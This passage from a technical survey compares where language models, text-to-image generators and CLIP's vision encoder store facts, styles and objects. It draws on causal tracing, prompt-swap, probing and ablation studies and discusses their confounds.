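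Sharma and colleagues also tested the order in which information moves. For 700 facts, they replaced the input to the recurrent path at chosen tokens with an average value, which kept later tokens from reading them. Blocking the words outside the subject, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by up to half when done in the early and middle layers. Blocking the subject impaired recall in the first layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of longer names, and again in layers 43 to 48, where it apparently sends information about the subject to the end of the prompt. The sequence is similar to the one in GPT models. However, this method hides a token from every later position at once. Sharma and colleagues could not cut the link between two particular tokens because the convolution leaks information to neighbouring positions. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling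 Factual Information Flow* (2025) later cut such links by writing Mamba's recurrence as a matrix of token-to-token influences and setting single entries to zero.

Factual recall in Mamba fits the claim about position and relative depth, but not the claim about a specialized component. ROME edits also work in Mamba, although whether edits work is a separate question from where recall happens.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the similarity comes from reading order. In a model that reads from left to right, the end of the subject is the first point where the model has processed all of "The Space Needle", and it is also a useful point to retrieve facts about it. Any architecture that predicts the next token would then tend to recall facts there.

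### Diffusion language models

This conjecture can be tested on models that do not process text from left to right. A masked diffusion language model learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens, and it has no causal mask, so every token can attend to the words on both sides. It generates text by starting with a row of mask tokens and replacing them over several steps. Image diffusion models also refine their output step by step, but the two otherwise have little in common.

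Park and Jo traced two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, alongside Llama and Qwen. They appended eight masks to each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask. The early site appeared again, in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token. They also ranked the layers by estimating each MLP's influence from gradients and by setting MLP outputs to zero. Both rankings correlated with the tracing results at 0.90 to 0.98.

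LLaDA's result matters more than Dream's because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream's developers started from the trained weights of Qwen2.5, so Dream could have inherited its early site from Qwen, and it does share Qwen's secondary early-attention effect. LLaDA's result means that a model can have an early site at the end of the subject without reading left to right.

Reading order may still affect how concentrated recall is. Park and Jo compared facts that the paired models knew with similar confidence, and found that the peak in LLaDA was only 18% to 57% as high as in Llama, while the peak in Dream was 41% to 72% as high as in Qwen. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions. The Dream comparison is better controlled, because LLaDA and Llama differ in more than their reading order.

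A shared location can also hide a different computation. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, hid the subject behind masks instead of adding noise, which suits a model that has seen masks throughout its training. They then restored parts of LLaDA's first nine layers (0 to 8) at the subject tokens and measured what share of the lost probability came back:

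- all of layers 0–8: 0.94
- attention in layer 0 alone: 0.24
- MLPs in layers 1–8 alone: 0.78
- attention in layer 0 together with MLPs in layers 1–8: 0.94

No single MLP layer recovered more than about 0.03, so the MLPs matter jointly. To find out what the first attention layer contributes, Guo and colleagues restricted what the subject tokens could attend to in that layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect when those tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, and 21% when they could attend only to each other.

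In their explanation, the first layer copies the relation into the subject's position, and the MLPs then look up the combination. In the Space Needle prompt, the lookup would start from something like "Space Needle, located in" instead of "Space Needle" alone. A GPT model cannot do this at the same token because of its causal mask, so its MLPs have to retrieve properties of the subject without access to the relation. Guo and colleagues found the same process in Dream. They also found that the lookup moved to the object's position when the object was visible and the subject was masked.

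This complicates the expectation, from Trott's levels of description, that functions transfer more readily than positions. Position transferred fairly well from Llama to LLaDA, but function transferred only in the loose sense that early MLPs retrieve facts in both models, since they seem to use a different key in each. Guo and colleagues also found an important role for the first attention layer in LLaDA, while Park and Jo reported an early-attention effect only in Qwen and Dream. The two teams corrupted the subject differently, which may be enough to explain the discrepancy.

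### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent language models replace the single MLP in a layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, runs the few with the highest scores and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) describes such a layer as a mixture of many associative memories instead of one. Even if the MLP claim holds for these layers, it doesn't identify which expert is responsible for recalling a fact.

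Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, studied factual recall in two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, while Mixtral-8x7B has eight per layer and uses two. For a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured how much higher the model's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) was for "Virginia" than for a wrong answer, "Milan". They added noise to the subject, restored the output of one expert layer, and measured how much of this difference returned. They chose the layer and the expert using 128 facts and tested them on 128 others.

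In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 of 48 raised the score difference by 0.90. One expert in that layer, number 69, accounted for 0.46 of this increase, about half, while the other active experts did much less on average. Expert 69's contribution from one fact did not help with another, and restoring it never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

In Mixtral, the chosen layer was 19, with an effect of 0.46, though the nearby layer 21 had a slightly larger effect. The best candidate expert contributed only 0.10, less than the other active expert. Only the pair of experts that the router had selected stood out, exceeding other pairs by 0.30 on average. Qwen3 uses eight experts at a time and Mixtral two, so if more active experts simply diluted each one's role, a single expert should matter less in Qwen3. Lu and colleagues therefore call the contrast between the two models counterintuitive.

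*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) removed the experts that models used most for a given type of fact. It scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. For capital cities, removing the ten most-used experts lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 1.0 to 0.76 in OLMoE and from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral. Mixtral's score fell least, even though Mixtral has the fewest experts (256) and so lost the largest share of them. Both papers therefore suggest that individual experts matter less in Mixtral.

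Neither result settles whether mixture-of-experts models have the early site. Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, where the late site would be. Their result for layer 44 of Qwen3 is consistent with the GPT map, but they did not test the subject's last token, where the early site would be.

### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Hybrid models combine attention layers with recurrent ones. Recent work on them mostly concerns facts in the prompt, not facts stored in the weights. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After reading a text, each model has two memories of it: a cache with the attention keys and values of every token, and a recurrent state of fixed size. They deleted one of these memories and then asked the model a question.

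With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up an item in a short dictionary or list. With only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero, even for very short lists. The models followed instructions about the language of the answer 70% to 80% as often as normal with only the recurrent state, but about 1% as often with only the attention cache. Deleting either memory puts a model in an unnatural condition, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the item from the first text in the language requested in the second.

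Recurrent layers are still involved in retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that, in hybrids, they help build the query that attention then uses to look up the item. This is compatible with the deletion experiment, in which the recurrent layers lost their memory of the text but processed the question normally.

Pure recurrent models can do at least some of this lookup without attention, so the same type of layer does different work depending on the layers around it. The results from Mamba-2.8b may therefore not hold for the Mamba layers of a hybrid, and would need to be tested there. These experiments do not address where a hybrid stores a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle.

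### Why would Qwen differ more than Mamba?

Taken at face value, the results are odd. Factual recall seems to be in different places in Llama and Qwen, even though both are transformers, yet it stayed in the same place when attention and MLPs were replaced altogether.

The results look odd partly because the claims being compared differ in detail. Qwen's strong effects are also in early layers at the subject's last token, but in a different component from GPT's. Mamba differs from GPT even more in this respect, because none of its components specializes in the early site. It was compared with GPT only on where the effects occur. The studies also corrupted the input differently, one with noise and the other with a substitute subject, and Choe and colleagues' severing experiment would have grouped Qwen with Llama.

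That still leaves the extra early attention in Qwen, which two groups found independently. Choe and colleagues looked for a cause. They first suspected long names, since attention has to combine the tokens of a name before the model can recognize it. But the difference between the families persisted with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. (The token after the subject gained importance in every model, perhaps because a single position leaves little room to gather information.)

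Choe and colleagues then compared the models' design choices. Neither MLP width nor the total number of attention heads separates the attention-centred Qwen models from the MLP-centred Llama models. Qwen's MLP widths (8,960 and 13,824) fall between Llama's (8,192 and 14,336), and Llama's head counts (512 and 1,024) fall between Qwen's (336 and 1,920). Both families use the same variant of attention. Vocabulary size does separate them, with about 152,000 tokens in Qwen, 128,000 in Llama and 50,000 in GPT-2, but so would any other trait that all Qwen models share. Choe and colleagues doubt that vocabulary size is the cause, because Llama's vocabulary is closer in size to Qwen's while its recall pattern is closer to GPT's.

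Training data is another possible explanation. Pythia and Mamba learned from the same data with the same tokenizer, so the comparison between them changed the architecture and little else, whereas Qwen and Llama come from different companies with different data. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) used Pythia and Mamba to test whether architecture affects which obscure facts a model gets wrong. Each 2.8-billion-parameter model answered 3 of 200 questions correctly, and both made factual errors on 182 of the same questions. That is about the overlap expected by chance, since Pythia made 187 errors in total and Mamba 195. The questions were too hard for the test to show much about recall. Different training data alone is not enough to change where recall happens, since GPT-2 and Llama also differ in data and mostly agree.

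The best clue to the cause comes from models that started from another model's weights. DeepSeek trained both Qwen and Llama models on outputs from R1, and afterwards the early-attention effect was present in the Qwen versions and absent in the Llama one, though the inconsistent 7-billion-parameter model is a partial exception. Dream kept Qwen's early-attention effect even though its developers removed the causal mask and changed the training objective. The cause therefore seems to arise during the original pretraining and to survive a good deal of later training. The effect is unlikely to be an accident of one random seed, because it appears in Qwen models of several sizes. But none of these experiments varied Qwen's design and its data separately. Doing so would require training the Qwen and Llama designs on the same data, as Mamba's developers did when they trained it on the same data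 as Pythia.

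## Where text-to-image models hold knowledge of styles and objects

Every language model in the previous section learned to predict text, so comparing them can't establish whether that training puts factual recall in the middle-layer MLPs. Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a better test because it resembles a small GPT, with a causal mask and alternating attention and MLP layers, but it comes from CLIP and learned only to match captions with pictures. If architecture alone determines where a network processes a subject, tracing "Van Gogh" through this encoder should lead to the middle-layer MLPs, as tracing "The Space Needle" does in GPT-2 XL.

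### Causal tracing when the output is a picture

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran this test on Stable Diffusion v1.4 in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, and traced the UNet as well. They used 1,344 captions, each about an object in a place, an artistic style, a colour or an action. They left out captions about viewpoint and number because the unmodified model often gets these wrong, which leaves no correct picture to restore.

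The researchers follow the three-run method of Meng and colleagues. In the first run, the model generates an image from the caption as usual. In the second, they add noise to the embeddings of key words, such as "Van Gogh", so that the image no longer follows the caption. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one layer's activations from the first run.

An image generator required two changes to the procedure. The first concerns time. Since the UNet runs at every denoising step, Basu and colleagues restored the chosen layer at all of the steps. At each step, the UNet also predicts the noise twice, once with the caption and once without, and the model exaggerates the difference:

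combined prediction = ε(z, c, t) + α · [ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t)]

Here *z* is the unfinished picture, *c* the encoded caption, *t* the step, and α a constant that sets how closely the picture follows the caption.

The second change concerns the measure. A picture has no "answer" whose probability could recover, so they used the CLIP-Score, the similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture and its vector for a caption:

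indirect effect = | CLIP-Score(restored picture, caption) − CLIP-Score(corrupted picture, caption) |

For a given caption, the second score is the same whichever layer the researchers restore, so they ranked layers by the first score alone. To set a threshold, they asked people to judge the restored pictures for ten captions per attribute. They kept the layers that worked for all ten and used the lowest average score among them. Layers that score above this threshold count as "causal".

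CLIP-Score is a coarser measure than the one used for GPT. When Basu and colleagues later removed 50 artists' styles from the model, the average CLIP-Score between the pictures and the artists' names fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, so removing a style can change the score by less than 0.1.

### Many sites in the UNet, one in the text encoder

The UNet has 70 layers: 26 in a path that shrinks the image, 5 in a middle block and 39 in a path that enlarges it. All three parts contained causal layers, most densely in the enlarging path. Which layers were causal depended on the attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back an artist's style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring cross-attention in the middle block brought back only actions. On the shrinking path, restoring a convolutional block brought back objects, and restoring an MLP brought back colours. Most cross-attention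 layers, where the text enters the UNet, were not causal, which surprised the researchers.

Probably not all of these layers store knowledge. The clean run's activations at later steps come from a picture that already shows the object, so copying them may give the corrupted run a rough version of the finished picture. Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. Basu and colleagues restored the convolutional block that had worked for objects and replaced the entire caption with noise in every later cross-attention layer, and the right objects still appeared. They conclude that a few active layers can bypass the text completely. But a layer that merely carries the emerging picture would produce the same result, even if it played no part in retrieving what an object looks like.

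The results were much simpler for the text encoder, where only one of the 24 layers (12 attention layers and 12 MLPs) was causal. This was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject. The same was true for all four attributes, and for the larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion v2-1, which has 46 layers.

### Does the training objective explain the single site?

CLIP's text encoder holds this knowledge at the same token position as GPT, but in a different component and at a different depth. Sharma and colleagues' suggestion about reading order also applies to the position in CLIP, because its encoder processes text from left to right. The differences in component and depth might come from the training objective, since architecture can't explain them if both networks have the same one. Matching captions with pictures doesn't require predicting the next word after "Van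 Gogh was born in", so it is less likely to produce MLPs that look up such facts.

That inference depends on two comparisons that are not quite fair. One is between different tasks. GPT has to retrieve "Seattle" because the prompt about the Space Needle does not contain it. A caption that ends "in the style of Van Gogh" already names the style, so the encoder may only need to pass the name on, leaving the UNet to produce the brushstrokes. A closer parallel to factual recall would be a caption such as "the British monarch", which describes a person without naming them, but the tracing captions included none of this type.

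The other is the number of layers restored at once. In both GPT-2 XL and the text diffusion model LLaDA, restoring a single MLP had almost no effect, and researchers had to restore several together to see what the MLPs contribute. Basu and colleagues restored CLIP's layers one at a time, so they would have missed a group of MLPs that matter jointly. If restoring several layers together still showed no effect in the middle MLPs, the GPT-style layout could not be what produces the GPT pattern. The training objective would then be the leading explanation, though CLIP's encoder also differs from GPT-2 XL in size, depth and training data.

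### Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on newer image generators, two of which have different text encoders. Stable Diffusion XL (SD-XL) combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd uses the encoder from T5, a Google language model that reads text in both directions.

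Neither SD-XL nor DeepFloyd had the single site. Their UNets differed too. Only about 5% of SD-XL's UNet layers were causal, and DeepFloyd's UNet had no strongly causal layers. The paper concludes that a single site arises only when a model has one text encoder and it is a CLIP encoder.

That conclusion has a confound for SD-XL, which uses two text encoders. One is a CLIP ViT-L, the same type as the encoder that has the single site in Stable Diffusion v1. If the researchers corrupted "Van Gogh" in both encoders but restored the first attention layer in only one, the UNet would receive one repaired description and one damaged one. It might then draw the wrong style even though the site exists and works as before. Basu and colleagues do not say whether they restored one encoder or both. Restoring the first attention layer of both at once would distinguish a site that has disappeared from two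 sites that each have a partial effect. Until someone runs this test, SD-XL is weak evidence against the 2023 finding.

DeepFloyd has only one encoder, so this objection does not apply. But its T5 encoder differs from CLIP's in several ways, and the direction of attention probably matters most here. In CLIP, tokens can't attend to later ones, so the tokens before "Van Gogh" can't contain anything about the painter, and the last token of the name collects information from the whole name. In T5, every token can attend to every other, and plots of its last layer for "a house in the style of van gogh" show attention in both directions. Information about the style may therefore be spread over many tokens, in which case restoring one would leave the others damaged.

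The LLaDA results are a reason for caution about this explanation, since LLaDA also has no causal mask but still has an early site at the end of the subject. However, the peak there was lower than in Llama, and a weaker site could fall below the fixed threshold that the image studies used. T5 may therefore have several weak sites instead of none.

DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion also have different UNets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the text encoder. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) comes closer to isolating it. The study paired diffusion transformers with T5, with one of SD-XL's CLIP encoders, and with a lookup table that gives every word a fixed random vector. The random vectors contain no linguistic structure, so a model that uses them has to learn the relations between words without that help. The study covers spatial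 relations, but the same design would suit styles or objects.

### LocoGen: giving a few layers a different prompt

Since causal tracing no longer pointed to a usable location, the 2024 paper introduced another test, LocoGen. Causal tracing damages the whole run and repairs one part of it. LocoGen starts from a healthy run and gives a few cross-attention layers a different prompt, which measures the direct effect of the text those layers receive. For an artist's style, it works as follows:

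1. The researcher writes pairs of prompts, one with the style ("a house in the style of Van Gogh") and one without it ("a painting").
2. The model draws the first prompt, but *m* neighbouring cross-attention layers compute their keys and values from the second. All other layers receive the original prompt.
3. The researcher calculates the CLIP-Score between the picture and the original prompt. A low score means that the style has disappeared.
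4. After averaging over many prompts, the researcher moves the window along by one layer and repeats the test. The window with the lowest average is the location.
5. The whole search runs with several values of *m*, and the smallest one that removes the style well enough wins.

The method is the same for objects, with "dog" in place of "Snoopy", for instance. For facts, the second prompt contains the desired answer ("Prince Charles" for "British monarch"), and the best window is the one whose picture scores highest against it.

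LocoGen searches only windows of neighbouring layers, which keeps the search short. Stable Diffusion v1-5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so there are 15 windows of two layers, compared with 120 possible pairs. But LocoGen can't find two distant layers that control a style together.

| Model | Layers replaced (*m*) | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1-5 | 2 | from 8 | from 6 | from 6 |
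| OpenJourney | 2 | from 8 | from 6 | from 6 |
| Stable Diffusion v2-1 | 3 | from 8 | from 8 | from 7 |
| SD-XL | 3–5 | from 45 | from 15 | from 45 |
| DeepFloyd | 3 | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | varies with the prompt | 12 for the US president, 6 for the British monarch |

In the first four models, a small group of neighbouring layers controls each attribute, whichever artist or object the prompt names. In SD-XL, the group is at most five of the 70 cross-attention layers. This finding carried over to a model where causal tracing had found no single site in the text encoder. The layers' positions carried over less well. Facts and objects are at the same location in v1-5 but 30 layers apart in SD-XL. Style begins halfway through the cross-attention layers in v1-5 and almost two thirds of the way through in SD-XL.

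Even these fractions depend on consistent layer numbering, and the paper numbers layers in two ways. One appendix numbers each layer's key and value matrices separately, which gives 32 entries for v1-5, while another counts 16 layers. The number 8 therefore refers to a position before the UNet's middle block in the first scheme and after it in the second.

Unlike the other models, DeepFloyd has no single "style layer". Each prompt has a location, but the location for Van Gogh differs from the one for Monet. Basu and colleagues link the encoder's two-way attention to their failure to edit DeepFloyd at these locations, but the variation between prompts remains unexplained.

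Five people rated the change in 132 pairs of pictures from the other four models on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5. Of their ratings, 92.58% were above 1, but this is a lenient definition of success because it counts even slight changes. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 87% of the total for facts, 62% for objects and 38% for styles, so the chosen layers often weakened an artist's style without removing it.

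Knowledge of a style can be traced to specific neurons within a layer. In Stable Diffusion v1-5, Basu and colleagues compared the keys and values that the selected layers produce for prompts with and without an artist's name, and ranked the 1,280 neurons by how much each differed between the two. Switching off the top 50 or 100 removed much of the style but also reduced image quality somewhat.

### What OpenJourney shows about architecture

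OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion v1 fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, another image generator. It holds knowledge of styles and objects in exactly the same locations as v1-5. Basu and colleagues infer that where a model holds this knowledge depends more on its architecture than on its training data.

The match supports only the narrower conclusion that fine-tuning leaves the locations in place, because OpenJourney inherited trained weights as well as an architecture. The Qwen distillations and Dream inherited Qwen's early-attention effect in much the same way. Stable Diffusion v2-1 is a better test of architecture, because its UNet is similar to that of v1-5 but was trained separately, with a different text encoder. In v2-1, knowledge of objects is at layer 8 instead of layer 6, and knowledge of facts is at layer 7 instead of layer 6. The paper suggests that the different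 text encoder caused these shifts. That may be right, but training runs can also differ by chance, and nobody repeated the training with another random seed to measure how far a location moves when nothing else changes.

The two Basu papers' findings on cross-attention seem to conflict, but they can both be true. The first found these layers mostly non-causal, and the second found that a few of them control the image. Restoring one cross-attention layer is rarely enough to recover Van Gogh's style while all the others still receive a corrupted prompt, but withholding his name from the right two layers can be enough to remove it. LocoGen also tests only cross-attention, so it could not have found the self-attention and convolutional layers that stood out in the first study.

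### Choices the prompt leaves open

Some of what an image generator has learned appears only when the prompt leaves details unspecified. Given the prompt "a photo of a person", the model has to generate a person of a particular age and gender. Replacing the text given to cross-attention is a poor way to find where the model determines these attributes, because the text doesn't specify them.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) used probes instead in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* They generated many pictures from the same vague prompt, had an external classifier label each one (as a man or a woman, for example), and trained a probe on every layer at every denoising step to predict the label. High accuracy means the choice can already be read from that layer. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, probes after self-attention were clearly more accurate than probes after cross-attention, and accuracy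 peaked near the middle block.

They propose that the choice starts from the random noise and that self-attention then spreads it until the parts of the picture match, so that the hairstyle and lipstick, for example, suit the same face.

Probes show only that information is present, so the researchers also intervened. They pushed activations along the probe's direction and measured how far the resulting images were from an even split between the groups. An even split scores 0, and the unmodified model scored 0.564 for gender, about what a 90–10 split would give. Steering after cross-attention reduced this to 0.365, while steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085, or roughly 56–44. Steering after self-attention also worked better for age (0.273, versus 0.612 after cross-attention) and race (0.298 versus 0.428).

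The paper also makes the stronger claim that the mechanism behind a default choice is distinct from the one that carries out an explicit instruction. As evidence, it reports that probes can distinguish pictures of men generated from "a photo of a person" from those generated from "a photo of a man", with 62% accuracy on new examples. For other attributes, accuracy ranged from 57% to 89%. But a difference in the prompt could leave traces in the activations even if the same mechanism produced the men in both cases. The paper also found that probes trained on explicit prompts reduced the gender imbalance just as well as those trained on vague ones, which suggests a shared mechanism.

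Zaleska and colleagues applied the probes to SD-XL and to SANA, a diffusion transformer, and in both models steering a selected subset of self-attention layers changed the picture more cleanly than steering all of them. In SD-XL, steering the 20 best of 70 self-attention layers made the prompt "a photo of the USA president" produce Barack Obama in 83% of cases, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. The claim that some layers matter more than others for default choices therefore extends beyond v1.5. However, the team didn't compare self-attention with cross-attention in SD-XL or SANA, so only one model supports the claim that self-attention makes those choices.

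### Following the text through a diffusion transformer

Diffusion transformers differ in how they take in text. PixArt-α and SANA still use cross-attention, but PixArt-α encodes the text with T5 and SANA with a small language model. FLUX processes text in a separate stream alongside the image stream, and the text representations change from block to block. The two streams exchange information in shared attention layers.

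Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, looked for a measure that would work in all three. They calculated how much each text token adds to each image patch:

contribution(i, j) = ‖ Σₕ Aₕ(i, j) · vₕ(j) · Oₕ ‖

Aₕ(i, j) is the share of attention that patch *i* gives to text token *j* in head *h*, vₕ(j) is the token's value vector, and Oₕ is the matrix that turns the head's result into an update of the patch. The double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. The formula sums the heads before taking the length, so two heads that push a patch in opposite directions cancel out.

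For a prompt such as "Albert Einstein walking in the street", they computed the contribution of the tokens for "Albert Einstein" in every block, averaged it over patches, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks. To test a ranking, they gave the top *K* blocks a neutral prompt about "a person" and checked whether Einstein disappeared. This test is essentially LocoGen, except that the blocks need not be adjacent. Their prompts covered 1,108 artistic styles and 171 other concepts, including celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content.

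The three models gave different pictures:

- In SANA, a narrow set of blocks ranked high for most concepts.
- In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, the rankings were more spread out, although some blocks recurred. Neutralizing the top four blocks removed about 80% of the artists' styles. Picasso took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about 12.
- In FLUX, which has 57 blocks, the type of concept made a large difference. Two blocks were enough for a noticeable effect on copyrighted characters, while knowledge of animals was much more diffuse.

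Zarei and colleagues suspect that abstract, simple styles occupy fewer blocks than detailed ones. They have little evidence for this, because they found the pattern by asking GPT-4o to describe groups of artists. The differences between the three models are better established but hard to explain, because the models also have different text encoders, training data and numbers of blocks. Studies disagree even on the number of blocks in SANA, with Zarei and colleagues counting 10 and Zaleska and colleagues counting 20.

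### Is the largest contribution the important one?

The formula measures the size of an update but not its content. Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with a brute-force search that tried every run of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best run lowered a measure of stylistic similarity by 0.081, and the six blocks with the largest contributions lowered it by 0.070. Choosing blocks by the ranking therefore achieved about 86% of the effect with a small fraction of the computation, but the largest contributors are not always the best set.

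Two other papers describe how size can mislead. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) studied one block of a text-to-image model that adds attributes such as the curliness of hair or the season. Setting the block's whole update to zero confirmed this role. However, the few dozen patches with the largest updates contained nothing relevant to the attribute, and they obscured the relevant patches in the analysis. The researchers had to discard the top 1% of patches, about 41 of 4,096 in each picture, before they could model how the block represents the attribute.

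The other problem is deciding which tokens to count. Many recent generators use a chatbot-style language model as their text encoder and wrap the prompt in a template, the fixed words and markers that such models expect around a user's message. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that image patches direct most of their text attention to the template tokens rather than the prompt. These tokens contain little information about the prompt when they leave the text encoder, but interventions showed that they maintain the object's identity inside the diffusion transformer.

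In such a model, measuring only the contribution of "Einstein" would miss part of what keeps Einstein in the image. The finding also limits the one part of the GPT result that carried over to CLIP, the importance of the subject's last token, because here tokens that are identical in every prompt hold information about the subject.

### Objects before styles, and text before image

*SplitFlux* (2025) applied a prompt swap to FLUX and found an unusually clean split between the blocks that control content and those that control style. FLUX has 19 blocks that process text and image with separate weights, followed by 38 that use shared weights. A second prompt determined the picture's content in 100% of cases and its style in none when given to blocks 20–29. It determined the style in 95% of cases and the content in none when given to blocks 30–57. It had no effect on either when given to blocks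 1–19.

The block numbers don't carry over to a UNet, but the order may. LocoGen also located objects in earlier layers than styles in Stable Diffusion v1-5 (layers 6 and 8) and SD-XL (15 and 45), though it located both at the same layer in v2-1. This order is a relational claim of the kind Trott describes, and it has held across a change of architecture better than any particular depth has. The order applies to where the text acts on the image. The first UNet study, which restored activations instead of swapping prompts, found that the first self-attention layer can bring back a style.

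*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) changed FLUX's pictures dramatically by intervening in the first 16 blocks, so SplitFlux's results don't mean that the first 19 blocks do nothing with the text. *DifFRACT* replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a small network that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active features, and traced how features in earlier blocks contribute to a chosen feature in a later one. Suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat in 89% of pictures. The two papers' results probably differ because a suppressed feature stays suppressed in everything the later blocks read, whereas a prompt swapped into blocks 1–19 is replaced by the original prompt from block 20 onwards. If so, the early blocks prepare the text and the later ones use it to shape the picture.

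Mazur and colleagues also examined how the text's influence changes between denoising steps, a difference the 2023 tracing had averaged out by restoring a layer at every step. They used a version of FLUX that needs only four steps. For features in the image stream, the share of the computation that came from the text fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the cat features in the text stream during the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two removed it from none. A claim that a particular block controls objects is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the denoising steps involved.

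This shift also occurred in another version of FLUX, where the image's share rose from 22% to 94%, and in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a separately developed diffusion transformer, where it rose from 9% to only 64%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium depends on its text for longer, so a researcher who applied the timing from FLUX to it might stop intervening too early.

An experiment in *DifFRACT* comes closer to testing factual recall than prompts that name a style do. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one, so the colour must come from what it learned in training. Mazur and colleagues traced the image feature for red back to text-stream features that are active on the words "stop sign" and promote red, competing with the features for "white". Suppressing the red feature alone corrected the colour in a minority of the pictures. Suppressing it together with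 three of the associated text features produced the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures, for stop signs and two similar cases, a black ladybird and a blue pomegranate.

An MLP that adds a known property at the words for an object resembles the early site in GPT, but the comparison is limited. The transcoders replace only MLPs, so the analysis could not have attributed the lookup to an attention layer. T5 had also processed the words "stop sign" before FLUX received them, so this text encoder may have retrieved the association with red, with FLUX's MLPs only passing it on.

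## What holds in vision encoders?

The GPT claim about factual recall refers to the last token of a subject and the probability of the next word, and a vision encoder has neither. It also receives only an image, so researchers cannot corrupt a name in the prompt, as they did with "The Space Needle" in GPT and "Van Gogh" in image generators. In a photograph, the Space Needle may cover dozens of patches, none of which corresponds to the last token of its name. Every patch in a vision transformer can also attend to every other, so information about the tower can spread across the image within a few layers.

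Researchers therefore can't test the original claim on a vision encoder, but they can study related questions, such as which layers and components the output depends on and whether individual components have recognizable functions.

### What researchers measure instead

Activation patching can be applied to an image classifier by measuring the score of a class instead of the probability of a word. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects, measuring the difference between the model's logits for "two" and "one". One image contained two objects and the other contained only one of them. Copying the state of the additional object's patch into the one-object run changed the answer from one to two, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the state of the shared object's patch from the one-object run into the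 two-object run changed the answer from two to one. That patch shows the same thing in both images, so by the middle layers its state must have contained information about the whole scene.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) applied causal tracing to CLIP's image encoder, which has no classes, so they used the similarity score between an image and a text. They added noise to the image, restored one token at one layer, and calculated Γ, the share of the lost similarity that returned. This is the scaled indirect effect that Sharma and colleagues used for Mamba, with similarity in place of probability. Kumar S and colleagues then compared Γ with the overlap between the token's patch and a box around the object that the text described, such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Over 100 samples, the correlation was only 0.062, and it stayed low in every layer. The tokens that mattered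 most were often not on the object.

Their overlap measure makes some cases look more striking than they are. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover together, so a patch that lies entirely inside a box 20 times its size scores only 0.05. One of their examples of a causal token with little overlap scored 0.049, so it could lie entirely on the target. Other highly ranked tokens had no overlap at all, so the basic observation still holds.

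Another method is to start from a neutral image and insert the internal states of chosen patches, as *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes in its overview of the field. The most detailed results on CLIP, however, come from removing components and measuring how much classification accuracy falls.

### Splitting CLIP's output into heads and patches

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that a transformer's layers add to a residual stream. CLIP reads its image vector from one extra token, the class token, so that vector is a sum of everything the layers wrote there. Leaving out a normalization step, which the paper handles separately:

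image vector = P·z₀ + Σₗ P·aₗ + Σₗ P·mₗ

Here z₀ is the class token's starting value, aₗ and mₗ are the attention and MLP contributions of layer *l* at that token, and P is a matrix that projects them into CLIP's joint image-text space.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested which terms matter by replacing them with their averages over many images. They then had each model sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes by choosing the class whose caption was most similar to the image. Averaging all the MLP terms at once lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points in three CLIP models of different sizes (from 75.3% to 74.1% in the middle-sized one, ViT-L). Averaging all the attention terms except those of the last four layers also had little effect, but accuracy collapsed when they averaged the last four as well.

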